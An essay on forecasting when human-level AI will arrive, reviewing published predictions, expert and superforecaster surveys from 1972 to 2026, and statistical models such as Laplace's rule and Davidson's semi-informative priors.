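A rival folk theory is that people predict AGI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who hoped to become immortal by uploading their minds to computers. According to Rodney Brooks, Maes plotted the dates they had publicly predicted for this against the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched for every person.

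Maes did not keep the data. The writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (The Technium, 2007), but his formal version is looser, requiring only that most favourable predictions about a technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future unimaginable. He found that even if every predictor lived to 100, only half of the predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime, short of the majority his version requires.

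Armstrong and Sotala tested the strict version on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AGI, so a prediction that fit the law perfectly would score zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero. Armstrong and Sotala didn't estimate how many would fall in that range by chance, but some would. A 55-year-old who expects to live to 80 and predicts AGI in 25 years would score zero even if their own lifespan had no influence on the prediction.

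AI Impacts avoided this difficulty by testing the law with the correlation between people's ages and their predicted waits for AGI. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AGI for that year, thirty-year-olds would predict a fifty-year wait and seventy-year-olds a ten-year wait, so the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, which is practically zero.

The evidence doesn't support Kelly's looser version either. In a comment on Armstrong's blog post, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and found that 31 of 65 predictions put AI within the predictor's lifetime, or 19 of 46 when each person counted only once. Maes may still have been right about uploading. As AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* argues, people are more tempted to predict uploading within their lifetimes because it might directly save them from death, which human-level AI on its own would not do.

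### The wrong column

The finding about experts was discredited in May 2016, when Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It had eight columns recording how each predictor had arrived at a date, for example by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these, "expert authority", marked exactly 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had classed as expert.

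The label seems to have meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. The predictor could be an expert who gave no reasons or an outsider who relied on what experts had said. The paper put AI researchers who did give reasons in the other group, which it called non-experts.

Some of the expert and non-expert labels were odd. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec all appeared in both groups, because they had explained themselves on one occasion and not on another. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the discredited *Life* article, counted as an expert. Grace saw only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95 predictions but thought the groups were too muddled to provide much evidence about expertise.

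Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what his coding of the data meant. He argued that three other reasons still supported the broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise in this area should be hard to acquire.

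Two of these points hold up well. The dates clearly show the disagreement. The psychological argument is that people become expert at judgements when they make them repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI does either. This is a reason to expect inaccurate forecasts, but not early ones in particular. The point about failed predictions is weaker, because the comparison between failed forecasts and the rest had the flaw that AI Impacts identified.

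The bulge at 16 to 25 years was also unaffected, because the count of all 95 predictions doesn't depend on who is an expert. For Grace's post, Armstrong redid the count with people sorted by what they actually worked on. AGI researchers here are those who work specifically on general AI. The last column of the table gives AI Impacts' median dates for the same groups, based on its own reading of each statement and only on predictions from 2000 onwards.

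| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date (predictions since 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

When the predictions are sorted this way, the median date from AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers, possibly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The original paper had found almost no difference between experts and everyone else, but here half of the "others" predicted a date more than 75 years away, compared with only 8% of AGI researchers. Among other AI researchers, nearly as many expected a wait of more than 75 years as expected one of 10 to 25 years.

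As Armstrong said, the data is "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If those are the group sizes, the 54% for AGI researchers represents seven predictions and the 13% for others represents one. If two of those seven had been for thirty years away instead, the 54% would have been 38%.

The recount also made the predictions less tightly clustered. In the original data, 36% of all predictions fell within a ten-year window, but after the recount the same share was spread over fifteen years. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to predict 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the "others".

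The 2026 RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, still quotes the result that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", without mentioning that this was an error that had already been corrected. Language models drafted most of the report's text.

### A small world

The larger weakness is that about 70% of the sample came from three groups. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions in the cleaned collection by source. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

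Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But he asked them all much the same questions over two years, so their answers are more like a small survey from 2011 than a record of what people have said since 1950.

The search favoured people near MIRI. The institute had created LessWrong, which published most of Kruel's interviews, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with friends in machine learning would have found a fairly different set of forecasts. He found several suitable ones that the collection had missed. The contractors had also assembled much of the collection without consulting the original sources, and Muehlhauser often found that secondary accounts of AI forecasts disagreed with the originals.

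The 95 predictions are a small part of those made publicly, and they are not a random sample. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, though that figure includes surveys.

### Always twenty years away?

This collection is least able to test the "always" in the joke, because it has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992. The others are a handful by the founders, who mostly predicted dates less than thirty years away, and a much larger number from the 1990s to 2012.

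Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias" in early expert surveys, meaning that experts put AGI about two decades away "regardless of when asked". Armstrong and Sotala found their bulge in published statements, counting each survey as a single entry. The RAND report adds that the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 24 years away at the time, still falls inside the two-decade window. But by the report's own figures, the survey a year earlier gave 2060, which was 38 years away, and a habit of always saying twenty years would not explain both answers.

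People in the collection, who mostly published their predictions between the 1990s and 2012, most often put AGI roughly 10 to 25 years away. This was especially common among AGI researchers and futurists. The collection can't show why they chose that range. The cynical explanation about careers fits the pattern, but so does honest uncertainty, and it can be reasonable to keep predicting AGI the same number of years away as time passes.

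It also cannot show whether these forecasts were too early. The median date in both versions is 2030, so a large share of the predictions cannot yet be scored. The answer is clear for the founders, but they account for only five of the 65.

Published predictions do lean early compared with survey answers from similar people. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with the public statements of comparable groups. For AI researchers, the median date was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in Kruel's interviews, which AI Impacts treated as one of the surveys. For AGI researchers, the corresponding dates were 2033 in public statements and 2040 in a survey of participants at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on AGI. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the public statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The overall difference was on the order of a decade.

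The matching was rough, and Kruel's interviews were in both sets of data. But the true gap could be wider, because a person who publicly agrees that AGI will exist by 2060 may privately expect it by 2040, and the collection records 2060. The gap probably exists because people with a surprising date are more eager to announce it than people who expect a long wait. Someone who knows the field only through its published predictions would think its members expect AGI about ten years sooner than they do.

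## What dates have surveys of experts given since 1972?

Surveys also include people who would never publish a prediction, so they are a useful check on published predictions. The oldest known survey about human-level AI dates from 1972, about three decades before the next. It polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence, and the AI researcher Donald Michie reported the results in 1973. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, his paper gives few details about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

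The question was how many years would pass before computers showed "intelligence at adult human level". Of the 63 people who answered, one said 10 years, 16 said 20, 20 said 50 and 26 said more than 50. The middle answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022. (Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint slightly different figures as percentages, but theirs add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly head counts.)

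The 17 people who said 10 or 20 years were too early by at least thirty years on any definition. The 20 who said 50 years were also too early. They missed by one year if machines reached adult human level in 2023, as some people now argue, or by four years so far if AGI still doesn't exist in 2026. The other 26 predicted only that human-level AI would not arrive by 2022, and they were right. They can't be shown to have been too early, because they named no latest date.

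The options were coarse, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years apparently had to choose between 20 and 50. Even so, the result doesn't fit the idea that early researchers always promised AI in 20 years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median of 50 years was longer than in almost all later surveys, which mostly gave 30 to 40. The MIRI collection of published predictions contains only eleven others from before 1980, fewer than the number of people who answered this poll. The founders may have spoken for many of their colleagues in 1960, when nobody ran a poll, but by 1972 they did not.

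### Small polls, 2006 to 2013

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field. The audience voted on multiple-choice questions. It included all the surviving participants of that workshop, many other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. The organisers didn't publish the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who published them.

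The organisers asked for the earliest date when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 23 (19%) expected this within fifty years, 50 said it would take more than fifty years, and 50 said never. The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 44 of 89 voters (49%) chose fifty years or less. The difference between these results is odd, even though understanding how to build a machine is not the same as building it and "every other aspect" is a demanding standard.

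Polls at specialist conferences gave much earlier dates. At the AGI-09 conference, 21 participants filled in a questionnaire. Their median dates for a 50% chance of AI reaching each milestone were 2030 for passing a third-grade exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing Nobel-level research. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference about "human-level machine intelligence", and the median date was 2050. Many of the same people attended both events.

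To get a broader sample, Müller and Bostrom asked roughly 550 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013 by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The survey defined this as a machine able to do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human".

| Group | Answers (response rate) | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
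| Participants at two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People often quote the 2040 in the bottom row, but participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced that figure. They were the most likely to reply and supplied 42% of the answers. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050, and Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as 2040 to 2050. The mean was much later, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few distant choices raise an average a lot.

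The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% chance, too few to matter much, but 28 did so for the 90% chance. If those 28 are counted as later than every named year, the median for the 90% chance moves to about the 60th percentile of the named years, which is later than 2075.

Some of the answers were also hard to reconcile. The questionnaire first listed research approaches that might contribute to such a machine, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". It then asked when the chance of such a machine existing would reach 50%, and only seven respondents ticked "never". Unless the rest skipped the question, more than twenty people gave a year after saying that no method would ever contribute.

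A bigger worry is that the sceptics, who would have given the latest dates, may have declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s and was a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To check for this problem, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, pressed them by email, and got three more answers. Two came from highly cited authors and were earlier than their group's median, while the third was 55 years later than the median of the philosophy conference. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry, but three answers are weak evidence, and the worry is about people like the 25 who still refused.

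### The same question, asked four times

The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The team writes to researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences and keeps the questions almost identical. It drew on two conferences at first and on six publication venues from 2023. HLMI in this series has the stricter meaning given earlier, which covers every task. The table gives the dates by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability. The 2016 date for full automation comes from *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a prediction-market question that cites an appendix to the 2023 paper.

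| Survey | Respondents | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (full automation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. AI Impacts' first report on the later survey, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), described the same change as a timeline about eight years shorter, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. (AI Impacts first calculated the 2022 date as 2059 and later corrected it to 2060.) Both descriptions are right, because six years had passed and researchers still expected roughly the same date. If they had again said 45 years, the date would have slipped to 2067.

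Then the date moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Neither the larger sample nor the wording of the question seems to explain the change. The 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else. And respondents who were asked in 2023 for probabilities by fixed years, a wording that produces later dates, still put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

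But forecasts for specific tasks barely changed. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the expected dates came forward by one year, and eleven of them moved later. This seems hard to reconcile with the forecast for a machine that does everything, which came forward by thirteen years.

The dates move so much partly because the forecast probabilities rise slowly from year to year. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, an average rise of two percentage points a year. For full automation, the probability rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. At that rate, a five-point change in the average respondent's probability moves the 50% date by about a decade. This is why the full-automation date could move from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116.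 The change of opinion was probably real, since the drop after 2022 was statistically significant in the half of the sample that the team tested, but measuring it in years makes it look bigger than it was.

The dates seem to have kept getting earlier. AI Impacts titled its 2024 results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Tasks and occupations

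The gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations is larger than any change in the HLMI date between surveys, and it has appeared every time. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but respondents saw them in different contexts.

Only the HLMI version included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the full-automation version began by estimating when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often a job in computing and mathematics, their own field. Someone who has just pictured the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date than someone who answers about "every task" in the abstract.

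Some respondents may also have overlooked the instruction, in both versions, to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their 2026 review for RAND, which describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

Even with the wording fixed, the date depends on how the answers are summarised. In the 2016 survey, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers for full automation were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The median answer for 50% gives a date of 2116, whereas the combined forecast from the same survey was 2138. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves both involve judgement calls. He argues for showing how widely individual answers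 vary, and for combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which would put the 2023 survey's date somewhere between 2047 and 2116.

That proposal is sensible if respondents had the same event in mind. I expect few people outside the field know it would be needed, because news reports usually give only the HLMI date. The survey shows that researchers in 2023 had become more inclined to expect human-level AI in the next few decades, but not that they had settled on a date around 2047, since asking them about jobs instead of tasks added 69 years.

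### Who answers, and who doesn't

In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took its survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis suggesting that about 10% is normal for a mailing list of that size, and a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would have no special reason to accept. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

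The date could still have been different if the other 85% had replied. Suppose they would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 instead of 50%. The average for everyone would then be 41.5%, and if the chance rose by two points a year, the 50% date would be at least four years later. The one relevant difference that the team measured was that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply. Those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, so a perfectly representative sample might instead have given a slightly earlier date.

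The choice of which group to survey affects the dates far more than who replies within that group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of volunteers, many of them junior AI professionals. Half of the volunteers expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey defined HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. This easier definition explains some of the difference from 2047, but the volunteers had also chosen to spend their time forecasting AI.

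### Superforecasters and standing panels

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four months they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments.

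Superforecasters and experts predicted when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Only nine of the experts on this question specialised in AI, and their median was also 2046. Discussion reduced the spread of the superforecasters' dates by 38%, but the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

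The tournament also shows that wording affects superforecasters' answers. They gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and a 74.8% chance by 2100. If the probability rises evenly in between, it is about 42% by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked directly about AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation, and the superforecasters' median was 13%. These answers don't strictly conflict, because Bostrom might accept something less than that as AGI. But the superforecasters' forecasts of economic growth do conflict. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, but only a 3% chance before 2100.

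The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026, its superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median year for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In the XPT, the superforecasters' date had been 14 years later than the experts'. The different question and experts may explain some of this reversal, but the superforecasters do seem to have moved their date much earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that progress over the previous 18 months was faster than both superforecasters and experts had expected.

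Asking about the panel's future opinion avoids a dispute over who decides when AGI has arrived, but a majority might not recognise AGI until years after it exists. Such wording is also easy to misread. For an earlier LEAP question, panelists predicted how the panel would answer later, and the Forecasting Research Institute presented the results as probabilities of the events themselves. But a panelist who expects 30% of the panel to pick a scenario may still think the scenario has only a 10% chance. After readers objected in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report. For the 2026 question, panelists do give a probability, but it is the probability that a majority of the panel will say AGI has arrived.

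### Has the distance stayed the same?

The table compares the surveys. It leaves out forecasts of full automation, and "years ahead" is counted from the year of the survey. Two further surveys of machine-learning researchers come from Hadshar's list. The 2019 one uses a definition, given in *Forecasting AI Progress*, that is easier to meet than AI Impacts' HLMI.

| Survey year | Group | What the machine must do | Median date | Years ahead |
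|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 63 computer scientists | Show adult human-level intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| 2006 | 123 voters at AI@50 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| 2009 | 21 participants at AGI-09 | Pass a Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | 35 participants at the Winter Intelligence Conference | Reach human level | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27–28 |
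| 2013 | 29 highly cited AI authors, also counted in the row above | The same | 2050 | 37 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2018 | Machine-learning researchers | Roughly HLMI | 2068 | 50 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | Do almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 | 38 |
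| 2022 | XPT superforecasters | Pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2060 | 38 |
| 2022 | XPT experts | The same | 2046 | 24 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | 24 |
| 2025 | Volunteer forecasters | Beat humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | 5 |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | Beat top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
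| 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |

Until about 2018, broad groups of researchers mostly put human-level AI between 37 and 50 years away, or further. The date they gave moved from 2022 in Michie's 1972 poll to the 2060s in the surveys of 2016 and 2018, or almost a year later for each year that passed. A constant distance of fifty years therefore fits these forecasts fairly well, and better than one of twenty, although the later surveys set a higher bar than Michie's.

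That pattern then broke in AI Impacts' series, which kept the definition fixed. The distance to the forecast date fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, three times as fast as the passage of time alone would have reduced it. The 24 years in the LEAP row are not good evidence that the decline stopped, because LEAP has a different panel and definition, and its date applies only if AGI arrives this century.

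Comparisons across series are less reliable, because Müller and Bostrom used only the wording that produces earlier dates. With that wording, AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a date of 2040 for HLMI, 17 years away. Müller and Bostrom had found the same date a decade earlier for a less capable machine.

Michie's is the only median date in the table that has passed. It was too early by at least one year, but nobody can yet measure the full error.

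## What can be inferred from a run of failed predictions?

Unless AGI has already arrived, every forecast of it whose date has passed was wrong. Muehlhauser had met people who concluded that because researchers over-hyped AI before, today's forecasts are probably too early as well. The failed forecasts support this conclusion only if unbiased forecasters would have left a different record, but their record would have been surprisingly similar.

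### Nobody can be too late yet

Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2035 and that 100 people in 1970 forecast its date. As a group they have no bias. Their dates form a bell curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 25 years, so half are too early and half are too late.

A historian who checks these forecasts in 2005 finds that about 12 have fallen due and all of them have failed. Their average date is 1993, 42 years before AGI will arrive, so the forecasters look far too optimistic. By 2026, 36 forecasts have fallen due, and all have failed. Nobody can tell which forecasts were too late until AGI arrives in 2035, when 50 people turn out to have predicted too late a date.

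The failure rate of 100% was therefore guaranteed, whether AGI arrives in 2027 or in 2100. Because the record is censored, the only error anyone can detect before AGI arrives is a forecast that was too early. Sarma and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that nobody can evaluate forecasters' accuracy on AGI because it hasn't happened, since a forecast of 1980 was plainly wrong.

A more useful measure is the share of a group's forecast dates that have passed. Once more than half have passed without AGI, the group's median date was too early, regardless of when AGI arrives. If the 100 people had centred their forecasts on 2015 instead of 2035, about 67 of them would have been wrong by 2026, and the bias would already be visible.

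The founders of the field clearly fail this test. The computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll fail it narrowly, since 37 of the 63 gave timeframes that have now passed. The MIRI collection of published predictions doesn't fail it yet, since its median date is 2030. Passing the test is weak reassurance, because forecasts centred on 2035 would pass in 2026 even if AGI were not due until 2100.

### Always about twenty years

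In the 1940s people often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and Bostrom (2014) observes in *Superintelligence* that the expected date has since been "receding at a rate of one year per year". A forecaster could reasonably give the same twenty-year estimate every time, so the cynical explanation, that forecasters are protecting their careers, need not be true.

Suppose that AGI needs a breakthrough, and that the chance λ of making that breakthrough is the same every year. The chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), which falls to one half when t equals ln 2 / λ. If λ is 3.5%, the median wait is 19.8 years.

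The formula has no term for how long people have already waited. An atom that has survived for a century is no closer to decaying than a new one. So a forecaster who knew that λ was 3.5% should have said "about twenty years" in 1956, 1976 and 1996.

Each of those three median dates had a 50% chance of passing without AGI, so the chance that all three would was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. That is bad luck, but no worse than tossing three tails in a row. The number of people who made the forecast doesn't matter. The 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop contain only three full periods of twenty years, so if a thousand researchers had said "twenty years" throughout, they would have a thousand times as many failed predictions as one researcher, but still only three outcomes against them.

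There is even less to explain for broad groups of researchers, whose surveys long implied a wait closer to fifty years. A constant median wait of fifty years corresponds to a λ of about 1.4%. Only one such period has passed since Michie's poll, and at that λ there was an even chance that AGI would not arrive during it.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between problems that yield to "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, and problems that need a new insight. A constant yearly chance of success is a reasonable model of waiting for an insight, but a bad model of grind, where each year of work should bring the solution nearer. Someone made a real mistake if they believed AGI was mostly a matter of building faster computers and still said "twenty years" after decades of faster computers.

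The model also assumes that the forecaster knows λ. In fact nobody knows it, and a long wait is evidence that it is low. The chance of getting through 70 years without AGI is about 9% if λ is 3.5%, and about 50% if λ is 1%. Someone who in 1956 thought these two rates equally likely should by 2026 put 85% on the lower one, under which the median wait is 69 years. So a constant hazard can explain a run of failed predictions, but forecasters should still learn from them. Someone who still predicts "twenty years" after 70 years without AGI needs some other evidence that it is getting closer.

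### Seventy years without success

The standard tool for learning from a run of failures is Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knew nothing about the universe except that the sun had risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the daily chance of a sunrise was fixed but unknown, and that before the first day every value between 0 and 100% was equally likely. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

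For AGI, each year since 1956 can be counted as a trial. After 70 failures, the chance that the next year also passes without AGI is 71/72. The chance for the year after, given another failure, is 72/73, and the tenth year's is 80/81. Multiplying these ten fractions gives 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. The same calculation gives an even chance of AGI within 71 years. As a rule of thumb, something that hasn't happened for N years has about a 50% chance of happening in the next N.

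Under this rule, seventy years of failure still leave a one-in-eight chance of AGI in the coming decade. But the figure depends on when the count starts. Starting in 1945, with the first digital computer, lowers it to 11%. Computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable in roughly 2000. If earlier attempts could not have succeeded without it, only the 26 years since then count as failures, and the figure rises to 27%. Philosophers were trying to represent thought as a system of symbols by about 1650, and counting from then gives under 3%.

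The answer can also depend on how the period is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one failed trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron treats it as ten failed one-year trials and gets 10/21, or 48%.

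Ada and Byron have the same data and use the same rule, but they started with different beliefs. Before they saw any data, Ada's version of the rule gave a 50% chance of an earthquake within a decade. Byron's gave a 50% chance in the first year alone, which implies a 91% chance over ten years.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the problem by letting the trials become infinitely short. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is then T/(T + t), whatever the unit. This gives 50% for the earthquake. For AGI it gives a 70/80 chance of no AGI in the next ten years, and so a 12.5% chance of AGI. The unit now hardly matters for AGI, because the record is long compared with ten years. Counting in decades gives 11%, and in months 12.5%.

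### How likely was success in the first year?

Laplace's rule has a worse problem, which a better choice of unit doesn't fix. It starts out too optimistic and stays that way for a long time, because it takes many failures to correct the initial error. Applied in 1956 with one-year trials, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years, which is more optimistic than even Simon was. (The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.) In *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, Tom Davidson points out that the rule would also have given the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year.

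In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) proposes correcting Laplace's rule by replacing the initial 50% with a "first-trial probability" drawn from comparable cases, while keeping Laplace's way of learning from failure. If the first-trial probability is 1/X, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(X + n). Laplace's rule is the special case where X is 2.

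Most of the work lies in choosing X, and Davidson uses four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build.** He lists eleven advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he adjusts for this and gets 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Very few have, so the yearly chance of one more should be below about 1/130.
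- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians have settled open ones at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.
- **Other transformative technologies under development in 2020.** If each had a high chance, the world should expect several new ones every decade, which seems unrealistic. This suggests a ceiling of about 1/100.

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. The table applies his formula and Laplace's rule to the ten years from 2026, with one trial per year.

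| Counting starts in | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 1956 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% |

The start date matters much less with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Starting in 2000 rather than 1945 then changes the estimate by less than half a percentage point, whereas under Laplace's rule it changes the estimate by more than a factor of two.

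People who never expected quick success learn little from its absence. Seventy years of failure lower a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/370, whereas under Laplace's rule the chance falls from 1/2 to 1/72. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. In his model, anyone who in 2021 gave AGI by 2036 much less than a 5% chance did so mainly because they thought that, as of 1956, AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, and not because of the failures since.

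A calendar year is also an odd unit of effort, since the field is far bigger than it was in 1956. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. Both quantities had been growing fast, so these definitions fit many more trials into the years to 2036. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. His overall estimate, which also allows a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, compared with 20% from the simple Laplace calculation.

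A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the model, called the method "useless", arguing that nobody can identify a first trial for AGI, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson's partial answer is that the same beliefs can be expressed without trials, as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two.

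The more serious limitation is deliberate. Davidson imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956 and hears each year only how much research is going on and that AGI doesn't exist yet. This person knows nothing about what systems such as ChatGPT can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 it more likely makes them too low. The numbers in the table are correct as estimates of what 70 years of failure alone imply, but they are unsuitable as forecasts.

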